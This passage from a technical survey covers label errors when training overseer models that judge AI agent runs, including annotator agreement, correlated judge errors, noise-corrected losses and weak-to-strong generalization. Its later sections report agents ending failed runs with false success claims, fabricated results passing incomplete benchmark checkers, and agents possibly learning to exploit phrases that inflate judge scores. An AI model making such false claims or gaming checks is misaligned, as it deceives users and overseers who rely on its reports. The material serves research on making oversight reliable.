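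Before seeing the verifier's output, the two external annotators agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of runs (κ = 0.57). They agreed less on process (κ = 0.45), probably because it is harder to judge whether each step was reasonable than whether the user got what they wanted.

Other teams report higher agreement. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students marked each rubric item as pass or fail and cited the steps that supported the mark. They reached κ between 0.77 and 0.88 on whether desktop agents had fully completed their tasks. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a model judge and human annotators, both using a rubric, agreed on 89% of 128 phone runs (κ = 0.77). A rubric alone can't explain the difference, since Browserbase's annotators had one too. Browserbase's vaguer tasks on live websites may also have lowered agreement.

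### Labels that changed after annotators saw the verdict

Browserbase's annotators first judged each run on their own. They then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 outcome judgements, or 16.6%, and 31 of these went from success to failure. All but one of the 34 changes were towards the verifier's verdict.

As a result, the κ between the verifier and the human labels rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Between the two annotators, agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but κ fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because it corrects for chance agreement, which increased as "success" became a rarer answer. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%.

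Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to annotators noticing failures they had missed. The cases they quote support this, because they depend on facts that anyone can check on the screen, such as the cheaper Porsche. The annotators also did not simply defer to the verifier. After the changes, the verifier still rejected 35% of the runs that they called successful, and the two annotators disagreed with each other on 18 runs, compared with 22 before.

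But the second round may also have made the labels less independent, because the annotators saw a detailed argument for one answer and were asked whether they agreed with it. A fluent argument that a trajectory failed can make a trivial flaw look decisive. The quoted cases all come from one annotator and all show the verifier being right, and the paper reports no blind check of the changed labels by a third person. Many of the changes were probably real corrections, but the share is unknown.

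The choice of labels matters for the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For the external runs, this claim is based on a κ of 0.58 for the verifier and 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators, but the 0.58 uses informed labels, which the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's output. The verifier's κ against the blind labels is 0.39, well below the annotators' 0.57. Its false-positive rate is similar with both sets of labels (5% blind, 4% informed), but its false-negative rate is 62% with the blind labels and 35% with the informed ones.

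Wan and colleagues used model judges to check labels in ways that better protect independence. For their benchmark, a coding agent flagged 51 human labels as suspicious, and two annotators reviewed each one. They corrected 12, discarded 7 that remained in dispute and left the other 32 unchanged, which shows they were willing to overrule the model. In a separate check, a person re-judged 71 runs on which a model judge and a fixed rule disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict. The person agreed with the judge on 48. Neither method can find an error that the model and the original label share, because neither sends such a run for review.

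### Re-examining expert labels

AgentRewardBench, released in 2025, contains 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. Experts labelled each run for success, side effects and needless repetition, and agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. None of the twelve model judges in the original test exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures according to the expert labels. Wan and colleagues report higher precision for two newer judges, 75.2% for CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini and 74.2% for their own 9-billion-parameter model. Their model also identifies far more of the successful runs (79.2%, compared with 53.6% for CUAJudge).

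The expert labels contain errors too. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs that the agent had ended itself and that were labeled "success". The expert rejected 8. In one of these, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot.

The 27% (8/30) that Rosset and colleagues call a false-positive rate is the share of success labels that are false. It does not estimate a, the share of failed runs labeled "success". Agents ended 595 of the runs themselves, and 312 of these are labeled "success" and 283 "failure". If 27% of the success labels are false, about 83 of these runs are false successes. If all the failure labels are also right, 283 + 83 = 366 runs failed, and a is 83/366, or about 23%. Agents ran out of steps in the other 707 runs, 663 of which are labeled "failure". Including those failures lowers a to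 about 8%.

With a sample of only 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The expert also applied Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, so some of the 8 may reflect a stricter standard. But if 27% is about right, a perfect judge would seem to miss about a quarter of the successes in this group.

Even an attentive expert makes many mistakes on hard cases. Wan and colleagues asked an expert who had taken no part in the labelling to judge their 278 benchmark runs blind, and the expert matched the final labels on 80.9% of them. Wan and colleagues chose these runs because their screenshots left the outcome unclear, so the error rate on ordinary runs should be lower.

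### Error rates that change with the agent

All the runs in CUAVerifierBench come from one small agent, Fara-7B. Rosset and colleagues also ran the judges from three benchmarks on runs by GPT-5, this time treating the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct. The WebVoyager judge accepted 60% of Fara-7B's failed runs and 72% of GPT-5's. The other two judges accepted 23% and 25% of Fara-7B's failed runs, and each accepted 49% of GPT-5's. A likely reason is that a stronger agent's failures look more like successes. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result outside agent work, where the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers improved.

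*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent cannot safely be assumed to hold for another, and recommends auditing a random sample of the new agent's runs. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of 1,373 pairs of instructions and long computer-use runs, eleven judges differed greatly in how well they accepted valid runs and rejected failed ones. The benchmark's failures are hard to spot because many of them are competent human recordings paired with the instruction for a closely related task.

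### Judges that make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority. This works well if their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that assumption with nine models from seven model families. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had also labelled. Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges tended to err on the same items and put the average correlation φ into a standard formula from survey statistics:

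n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 9/4.13 ≈ 2.2, so the average of the nine judges' errors is about as variable as the average of two independent judges' errors. Adding more judges barely helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6 here.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas a majority vote of equally accurate but independent judges would have been right on about 94%. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if they were independent. Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from two companies. Algorithms that infer each judge's accuracy and weight the votes accordingly closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual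 accuracy and that expected from independent judges.

Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models increased the independent evidence, and a panel of six frontier and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. This larger panel was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models on that dataset (91.5% compared with 93.3%), although it did better on a second one.

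Neither study used agent runs, and Kohli notes that the correlation may differ for tasks such as code review. But agent runs have an obvious source of shared error, because every judge reads the same final report.

Suppose three judges label 1,000 failed runs, and all three wrongly accept 100 of them because each ends in a persuasive false report. Each judge also wrongly accepts one in nine of the other 900, independently of the other judges. Each judge then wrongly accepts 200 runs in total, and the correlation between their errors is 0.44, within the range these studies measured. If all their errors were independent at the same rate, a majority would accept 104 failed runs and all three judges would accept only 8. With the shared errors, a majority accepts 131 and all three accept 101.

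Majority voting among the judges cuts the scattered errors from 100 to 31 but removes none of the shared ones. Keeping only unanimous verdicts removes nearly all of the scattered errors, but also none of the shared ones. The majority labels used to train an overseer contain fewer false successes than one judge would have produced, but about three quarters of those that remain have the same recognisable feature, a persuasive false report.

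## Random label errors and how training can correct for them

A majority vote doesn't remove shared false successes, because something in the runs causes them. Errors with no such cause are easier to deal with. A label error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the run was truly correct. Every wrong run then has the same false-positive rate a, and every correct run has the same false-negative rate b. Real labels only approximate this, but the assumption makes it possible to work out exactly what an overseer learns.

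### The chance of a positive label

Take all the runs that look alike to an overseer, and let p be the share of them that are truly correct. A run from this group can get a positive label in two ways. Either it is correct and escapes a false negative, which has probability (1 − b)p, or it is wrong and receives a false positive, which has probability a(1 − p). The sum is

P(positive label) = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p = a + Jp.

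Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, use this identity in one of their proofs. In the running example, a = 0.10, b = 0.20 and J = 0.70, which gives:

| True chance of being correct, p | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive label | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.80 |

Developers usually train overseers with *cross-entropy*, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the overseer gave to the label. The average loss is lowest when the overseer's score equals the frequency of positive labels, so with enough data the overseer learns to output the values in the bottom row of the table.

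As long as J is above zero, the bottom row rises whenever the top row does. An ideal overseer trained on these labels therefore ranks runs in the same order as one trained on perfect labels, and best-of-N selection picks the same run. This holds even at J = 0.1, although learning the ranking then takes far more data.

Label errors compress the scores into the range from 0.10 to 0.80. The scores are well calibrated to the labels but not to the truth, since a run that scores 0.80 is certain to be correct. A developer who samples runs until one scores above 0.9 would never stop. A run that is equally likely to be correct or wrong scores 0.45 instead of 0.5, so keeping the threshold at 0.5 rejects runs whose true chance of being correct is between 50% and 57%. If a and b are known, computing p = (score − a)/J undoes the compression.

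At J = 0 no amount of data helps, and when J is negative the overseer ranks wrong runs above correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reports the same boundary for a small model trained to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Random errors also lower an overseer's measured AUC when the test labels contain them. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the relation

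AUC on noisy labels = (1 − f₁ − f₀) × true AUC + (f₁ + f₀)/2,

where f₁ is the share of positive labels that are false and f₀ the share of negative labels that are false. In the running example these are 50/450 and 100/550, so a perfect overseer would measure only 0.85. If just 50 of the 1,000 runs were truly correct, with a and b unchanged, a perfect overseer would measure 0.64. The formula lowers every overseer's AUC in the same way, so a comparison of two overseers on the same noisy test set still favours the better one if the set is large enough.

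### A loss that is right on average

Natarajan and colleagues change the loss so that training on noisy labels costs, on average, what training on true labels would have cost. Write loss(correct) for the loss the overseer would incur if the run were truly correct, and loss(wrong) for the loss if it were truly wrong. The task is to find a loss L₁ for positive labels and a loss L₀ for negative labels that satisfy two equations:

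(1 − b)L₁ + bL₀ = loss(correct), for a truly correct run,

aL₁ + (1 − a)L₀ = loss(wrong), for a truly wrong run.

The solution is

L₁ = [(1 − a)·loss(correct) − b·loss(wrong)] / J,

L₀ = [(1 − b)·loss(wrong) − a·loss(correct)] / J.

In the running example, L₁ = [0.9·loss(correct) − 0.2·loss(wrong)]/0.7 and L₀ = [0.8·loss(wrong) − 0.1·loss(correct)]/0.7. A truly correct run gets a positive label 80% of the time, so in its average loss, loss(correct) has weight (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1)/0.7 = 1 and loss(wrong) has weight (−0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.7 = 0. For a truly wrong run, the same calculation gives loss(wrong).

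The correction is right only on average. Suppose the overseer gives a correct run a score of 0.9, so the clean cross-entropy is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The corrected loss is −0.52 if the label is positive, which happens 80% of the time, and 2.62 if it is negative, which happens 20% of the time. These average to 0.11. A single wrong label therefore pushes training hard in the wrong direction, and only many other runs can cancel its effect.

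A flipped label changes the corrected loss by the difference between loss(correct) and loss(wrong), divided by J, so the noise grows as J shrinks. For a truly correct run, the variance from the label is b(1 − b)/J² times the square of that difference. The factor b(1 − b)/J² is 0.33 in the running example and 6 when a = b = 0.4, so the second case needs about 18 times as many runs for an equally precise average. The error bounds that Natarajan and colleagues prove also worsen in proportion to 1/J. On a heart-disease dataset with only 270 examples, training with their corrected loss gave 83% accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped and 57% when 40% were flipped.

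A simpler method from the same paper only reweights the labels. In the running example, positive labels get a weight of 0.55 and negative labels 0.45, so accepting a run is worthwhile exactly when its chance of a positive label exceeds 0.45. This corrects the yes-or-no decision but doesn't restore calibrated scores.

### Correcting the prediction instead of the loss

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call the method above *backward* correction because it reverses the effect of the errors. They compare it with *forward* correction, which applies the errors to the overseer's prediction. If the overseer gives a run the score q, the program computes a + Jq, the chance of a positive label if q were right, and compares it with the label using ordinary cross-entropy. The best fit has a + Jq equal to a + Jp, so q equals p. After training,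 developers use q directly.

Forward correction never divides by J and never produces a negative loss. It also limits the loss from any one label. Under plain cross-entropy, the loss for a positive label grows without limit as the run's score approaches zero. Under forward correction with the running rates, that loss is at most −ln 0.10 = 2.3, because the calculation includes a 10% chance that a wrong run is labeled positive.

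Patrini and colleagues tested both methods by flipping labels at known rates. For film reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels on one kind of review and 5% on the other. For photographs, they changed 60% of the labels in some categories to a similar category, such as cat to dog. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Task and network | No flips | Flips, no correction | Backward | Forward |
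|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, simple network | 86.7 | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Photographs, 32-layer network | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 |

The film reviews are closer to an overseer's task because they have only two classes, and the two corrections perform about equally well on them. Part of the uncorrected network's lost accuracy probably comes from using the wrong threshold. With these error rates the correct threshold is 0.325, and a network that keeps 0.5 misclassifies every review in the more heavily flipped class unless it is at least 82% certain. Across all of Patrini and colleagues' experiments, forward correction usually did better. They suspect a numerical cause, since both methods are optimal with unlimited data.

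### Losses that tolerate errors without correction

Some losses need no knowledge of the error rates. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, study losses for which loss(correct) + loss(wrong) is the same for every score. Absolute error is one of them. For a score q, it is 1 − q if the run is correct and q if it is wrong, and the two always add up to 1. If a and b both equal some rate e, the expected loss on noisy labels is

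(1 − e)·loss + e·(1 − loss) = e + (1 − 2e)·loss.

If a loss function's values for the two possible labels always add up to the same number, random label errors at a rate e below one half only shrink the expected loss and add a constant to it. The model that minimises the noisy loss therefore also minimises the clean one. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition, because its two losses add up to 1.4 at a score of 0.5 and to 4.6 at 0.99.

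Ghosh and colleagues compared cross-entropy with absolute error on film reviews, among other data. With 30% of the labels flipped in both directions, accuracy fell from 88% to 65% under cross-entropy and from 88% to 74% under absolute error.

However, absolute error trains slowly. Suppose an overseer gives a run a score of 0.01 and the label is positive. Cross-entropy pushes the score up about a hundred times as hard as absolute error does. The weaker push from absolute error helps if the label is false, but if the overseer is wrong, as it often is early in training, the overseer will take a long time to improve.

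Absolute error also works less well when a and b differ, as they usually do. In the running example, it still separates runs at a noisy probability of 0.5 instead of 0.45. The guarantee that Ghosh and colleagues prove for this case requires a perfect score to be possible on the clean problem, so the overseer would always have to be able to determine from the run whether it was correct. Absolute error also makes the overseer's scores uncalibrated, because the best response is always a score of 0 or 1.

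For ranking, the unequal rates matter less. In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) consider training on pairs of runs, one labeled positive and one labeled negative, with a loss that depends on the difference between their scores. They prove that if the loss has the constant-sum property, random errors again only shrink the clean loss and add a constant, whatever the two rates are. This suits an overseer used only for best-of-N selection, but not one whose scores must be probabilities, because Charoenphakdee and colleagues also show that such losses cannot recover p.

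### How large networks memorise random errors

The results so far apply to an overseer trained on unlimited data. With a limited number of runs, a large network can lower its loss by memorising individual labels, including the false ones.

If 20 of 100 similar correct runs are labeled "wrong", an overseer that scores them all at 0.8 has an average cross-entropy of 0.50. If it can tell the runs apart, it can reduce the loss to zero by scoring the 80 labeled "correct" at 1 and the 20 labeled "wrong" at 0. Agent runs are easy to tell apart because each is long and contains many incidental details, such as file names and error messages. But these details don't help predict whether the next run is correct.

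In 2017, researchers trained several image networks on random labels and found that the networks could memorise them, an experiment that *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) mentions. Memorisation probably explains much of the fall from 88% to 65% on film reviews, since the error rates there were equal and the correct threshold had not moved. Ghosh and colleagues found that cross-entropy became less sensitive to wrong labels when they used more dropout, which makes memorising harder by switching off random parts of the network during training.

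The corrections above do not identify which labels are false, so they do not prevent memorisation. Backward correction can encourage it. With cross-entropy, L₁ falls without limit as the score of a run with a positive label approaches 1, so a network can keep lowering its loss by making its scores for memorised runs more extreme. Natarajan and colleagues assume a bounded loss, which cannot fall without limit.

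More data helps because the same details appear in runs with different labels, so a rule that fits one false label gets more of the other labels wrong. Patrini and colleagues note that, in theory, high-capacity models tolerate almost any level of random error if they have enough examples. Pan and colleagues trained their verifier on 2,636 runs, which is few by that standard for a network with billions of parameters.

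Early stopping means ending training before the network memorises the label errors. It works because true labels on similar runs push the network in the same direction, while random errors push in conflicting directions and take longer to fit. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern when they used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics problems, half of which had a wrong reference answer. At first, the model's true accuracy rose about equally on the correctly and incorrectly labelled problems. Later, it kept rising on the correctly labelled problems and lagged behind on the others. This is only indirect evidence because the experiment trained a problem solver rather than an overseer, but the same mechanism should apply.

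Developers can choose when to stop training by measuring AUC on held-out runs. These runs can have noisy labels too, because random errors do not change which version of the overseer has the highest AUC on average.

### Runs of one task share their errors

Natarajan and colleagues assume that each label flips independently of the others. Agent data usually violate this assumption because developers grade several runs of each task with the same tests. One fault, like the required sentence in the pandas task, can therefore mislabel many runs.

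Suppose the 1,000 runs in the running example come from 125 tasks with eight runs each, four correct and four wrong. If errors were independent, the chance that all four correct runs on a task were labelled negative would be 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so this would probably not happen on any of the 125 tasks. Now suppose that 25 tasks have tests that reject every correct run, and the other 100 tasks have no false negatives. There are still 100 false negatives in total, and the overall values of a, b and J are unchanged. But J is 0.90 on the 100 tasks without false negatives, while on the 25 flawed tasks b is 1 and J is −0.10, so wrong runs on those tasks are slightly more likely than correct ones to be labelled positive.

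The formula that Kohli applied to judges also shows how much evidence such labels contain. If φ is the correlation between label errors on the same task, then 1,000 runs, with eight per task, provide as much evidence about the errors as 1,000/(1 + 7φ) independent runs. This is equivalent to 125 independent runs if the runs of a task share all their errors, and 222 if φ is 0.5. With φ at 0.5, doubling the number of runs per task increases the equivalent number from 222 to only 235, while doubling the number of tasks increases it to 444.

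Shared errors are also easier to memorise. All eight runs contain the same issue text, so an overseer that learns "runs on this issue fail" fits every false negative on the task. Early stopping offers less protection because all eight labels train the overseer toward the same false prediction. If developers split their data by run, some runs of the flawed task end up in the held-out set with the same false labels, so memorising the task improves the held-out score. Developers can avoid this by splitting by task instead.

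Clustered errors can still average out if there are many tasks and their faults are unrelated, for example if one test requires a certain sentence and another a certain function name. The experiment by Yang and colleagues had this structure, since all the runs of a problem shared one wrong answer, and the model still improved on the mislabelled problems at first. But the faults in coding tests follow a pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that they are much more common in tasks that look hard, so the chance of a false negative depends on the task, and one pair of error rates cannot describe all the runs.

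### The effect of wrong error rates

Forward and backward correction both need a and b, and estimating these from the noisy labels alone requires further assumptions. Rates measured for one source of labels may be far off for another. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for three reward models. One for mathematics had a = 0.02 and b = 0.39, another had a = 0.22 and b = 0.32, and one used on code had a = 0.53 and b = 0.23.

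If developers correct with guessed rates a′ and b′, and J′ = 1 − a′ − b′, the score that fits the labels best is

(a + Jp − a′) / J′.

The true rates in this table are still 0.10 and 0.20:

| Guessed a′ and b′ | Score at p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (no correction) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 (too low) | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 and 0.20 (right) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
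| 0.10 and 0.30 (b′ too high) | 0 | 0.58 | 1.17 |

Guesses that are too low leave some of the compression in place but keep the order of the runs. A guess that is too high can require probabilities above 1, which are impossible. Under forward correction, every run with p above 0.86 then gets a score of 1, so the overseer can no longer tell the best candidates apart, which it must do for best-of-N selection. Under backward correction with cross-entropy, the average loss on these runs has no lower limit, and training can become unstable. Guessing low is therefore safer. To avoid numerical problems, Patrini and colleagues suggest an adjustment to backward correction that has the same effect as lowering both guesses.

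Experiments differ on how much accuracy falls when the guessed error rates are wrong. Natarajan and colleagues deliberately misstated the rates by up to 0.4 on six small datasets, and accuracy mostly stayed close to its level with the true rates. But the two true rates were equal in these tests, and if both guesses are off by the same amount, the threshold stays at 0.5 and accuracy may hardly change even if the scores are badly calibrated. Patrini and colleagues found much larger drops on images of handwritten digits with 60% of the labels flipped in some classes. Forward correction reached 97.3% accuracy with the true rates and 64.9% with rates estimated from the noisy data, compared with 53.0% for no correction. On film reviews with a recurrent network, using estimated rates lowered accuracy by only half a point.

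## Systematic label errors and which of them an overseer learns

Unlike a random label error, a *systematic* one has a chance that depends on a feature of the task or run, such as wording, length or difficulty. The argument that an overseer learns such errors is short:

1. Training lowers the loss when the overseer predicts the label, whether or not the label is true.
2. Some false labels follow a pattern that shows in the run or the task.
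3. The overseer has the capacity and the data to learn that pattern.
4. So the overseer learns to repeat those errors.

How many label errors follow a visible pattern depends on where the labels come from. Researchers agree on what the loss measures and disagree mainly about what a strong model does with a pattern it could learn.

### The running example with all false negatives in one group

In a variant of the 1,000-run example, the 50 false positives are still random, but the 100 false negatives are now all fixes that omit wording the task never stated, as in the pandas task. The overseer can recognise these fixes. The values of a, b and J do not change.

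With unlimited data, the overseer outputs the frequency of positive labels in each group it can tell apart:

| Group | Runs | Score if errors are random | Score if false negatives fall on one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the wording | 400 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Correct, without the wording | 100 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Wrong | 500 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With random errors, every correct run outscores every wrong one, so the AUC is 1.0. In the last column, a fifth of the correct runs score below all the wrong ones, so the AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80.

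Training strongly favours the worse overseer, because learning to recognise the group lowers the average cross-entropy to 0.16, while an overseer that ignored the wording would have 0.41. Forward correction with the right a and b doesn't solve the problem. It gives the 100 correct fixes a score of 0, the same as the wrong runs, and with these ties the AUC is only 0.90.

The damage doesn't show up on held-out labels from the same tests. On those labels, the overseer that learned the errors has an AUC of 0.95, while one that ranked every run correctly would have 0.85. Unlike random label errors, these errors give the worse overseer a higher score, so a developer who picks the version with the highest held-out AUC will pick the worse one.

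The ranking fails only because nearly every label in the group is false. Suppose the overseer cannot tell the 100 fixes from another 100 correct ones with true labels. It then scores all 200 at 0.5, which is still above the wrong runs' 0.10, and the AUC returns to 1.0. In this example, more than 90% of the labels in a recognisable group of correct runs must be false before the group scores below the wrong runs. A real overseer is less sure which runs are wrong, so a smaller share of false labels can change the order.

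### Error rates that vary from run to run

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let both error rates depend on the individual input x. The chance of a positive label becomes

a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x))·p(x).

If a(x) and b(x) are equal for each run and below 0.5, this value is above 0.5 exactly when p(x) is. Label errors then don't change yes-or-no decisions made at a threshold of 0.5, no matter how much the error rates vary between runs. They can still change how runs are ranked. For example, a run with p = 0.9 and an error rate of 0.4 gets 0.58, while a run with p = 0.7 and no label errors gets 0.70.

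Menon and colleagues also prove that the ranking survives if errors are most common on borderline cases and become rarer as cases become clearer, provided the two error rates don't diverge in the wrong direction. This fairly describes people who make mistakes on difficult examples. In one experiment, they flipped 30% of the labels on handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on the digits that were easiest to confuse, and an ordinary linear model still classified 94% of the test digits correctly. The errors from the unstated wording are different because they affect only correct runs, many of which a maintainer might find perfectly clear.

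When error rates can vary freely, no method that uses only the noisy labels can remove the problem. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves this with two situations that produce identical data. For example, suppose half the runs of some kind are labeled "correct". This could happen because two thirds are correct and a quarter of those were mislabeled as incorrect, or because one third are correct and a quarter of the rest were mislabeled as correct. Collecting more labels can't distinguish these cases, so it can't settle whether to accept runs of this kind. In the worst case, any method's error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least a sixteenth of the upper limit on a(x) + b(x).

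Avoiding this problem requires some clean labels or knowledge from another source. A pretrained overseer has such knowledge because it was trained on a great deal of code, and it may be able to recognise a sound fix whatever its error message. The theorem therefore doesn't determine what such an overseer will learn.

### Errors the overseer can and cannot recognise

Real label errors often follow patterns. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a statistical test showing that label errors in Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs, depend on the photograph and not only on its category. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

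An overseer can learn a pattern only from what it reads, usually the task and the trajectory. The cause of a label error may be visible in the trajectory, possible to infer from the task, or hidden in the environment.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, where a program checks the final state of a database. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent ended nearly half of the failed runs by claiming a success that the database did not show. When five model judges rated a sample of the runs, phrases such as "successfully" raised their ratings by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the true outcome, and no judge exceeded an AUC of 0.65. These phrases are visible in the trajectory, so an overseer trained on the judges' labels could lower its loss by giving higher scores to runs that contain them. An agent trained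 on the overseer's scores could then learn to use them.

A simple classifier based on word counts learned the opposite lesson from the database labels. It treated confident closings as a warning sign and reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Some of this reversal comes from selection, because Advani had picked out the false successes partly by such phrases. But the rest of the run also contains plenty of evidence. On an easier split of the data, a version that never saw the closing message scored 0.92, and one that saw only the closing message scored 0.93. If a word-count model can learn either lesson from a few thousand runs, a large overseer will have enough capacity to do so too.

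Visibility also depends on what developers show the overseer. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one judge receives only the goal and the final answer, while another receives every thought, tool call and observation. Only the second can detect when no observation supports the agent's claim.

A fabricated result that passes is a mixed case, because the fabrication is visible in the trajectory but the gap in the checker is not. *Veritas* (2026) audits the official checkers of several agent benchmarks and lists 19 that omit a check the task requires. One of them does not check the exercise boundary in an option-pricing task (the price at which exercising the option early becomes worthwhile), so an agent could invent that part of the answer and still pass.

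Suppose 100 runs each contain an invented result, and 20 of them pass because their tasks have incomplete checkers, while the other 80 fail. An overseer that detects only the fabrication scores all 100 at 0.2, which is low enough to reject them. A more capable overseer that can also identify which kinds of task have incomplete checkers scores the 20 at 1. Greater capacity makes the overseer worse in this case, because it can learn which tasks let a fabricated result pass.

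A flaky test may pass or fail on identical code because of a hidden cause, such as the timing of a network request. *Veritas* lists 5 checkers with inconsistent or nondeterministic behaviour. If nothing in the run or task predicts the outcome, these errors are random to the overseer and average out over enough runs. But if the overseer can tell which tasks depend on a network, it learns the failure rate for those tasks. If a test rejects 30% of correct runs, the overseer scores correct runs at about 0.7, which distorts calibration but seldom changes how runs are ranked.

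An overseer can learn a systematic label error without seeing its cause if the error correlates with something the overseer does see. For example, if long runs hit a time limit on the grading machine more often, an overseer that never sees the time limit can learn to mark down long runs. Overseers pick up other accidental patterns in the same way, including the habits of the one agent model whose runs they learned from.

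### How a student can outgrow its teacher

The main evidence against the inheritance argument comes from *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, demonstrated it by fine-tuning models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

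(student − teacher) / (strong model trained on true labels − teacher).

A student that copies its teacher exactly recovers none of the gap, but on 22 language tasks the largest students often recovered more than half of it. Larger students also repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least from limited data.

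The students did much worse on the task closest to an overseer's, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. It had seen no example twice, so it was learning how the teacher errs rather than memorising individual labels.

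Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove conditions under which a student corrects its teacher. Inputs with false labels must have enough close neighbours with true labels, and the student must usually give neighbours the same answer. Copying the false labels would then force the student to disagree with true labels nearby or to give inconsistent answers. For inputs of one class, their bound has the form

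true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c) + a penalty for inconsistent answers,

where α is the share of false labels and c measures how far the neighbourhoods of correctly labelled inputs reach into the falsely labelled ones. At c = 0, the false labels add fully to the bound. When c is above two thirds, the middle term becomes negative.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative in the opposite case. A student that only counts words could copy the rule perfectly and learn nothing else, so the student they used was instead a classifier trained on sentence representations from a pretrained language model. On negative reviews, where c was 0.85, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five training runs. On positive reviews,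 where c was 0.50, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%.

Suppose a coding agent's correct fix is labelled "incorrect" because its error message lacks a required sentence. The most similar run is the same fix with that sentence included, which is labelled "correct". An overseer that scores the two alike cannot learn to reject the first without also rejecting the second. An overseer that is sensitive to the wording of error messages can distinguish them, and the loss does not discourage it from doing so.

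Later theory mostly credits the student's gain to something that keeps it from copying the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training includes stronger regularisation, or training stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a small neural network with plentiful data and find that it corrects labels early in training, but that further training can undo some of the gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises an earlier result that the student beats its teacher by roughly as much as it fails to fit the teacher's labels. That result usually assumes that the student can represent the truth.

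*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the most exact account so far, but it covers only squared error and linear learners, such as a linear layer on top of a frozen network. It shows that the student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers have the same average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A labeller's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the overseer it will produce unless one also knows which of the labeller's errors the overseer can represent.

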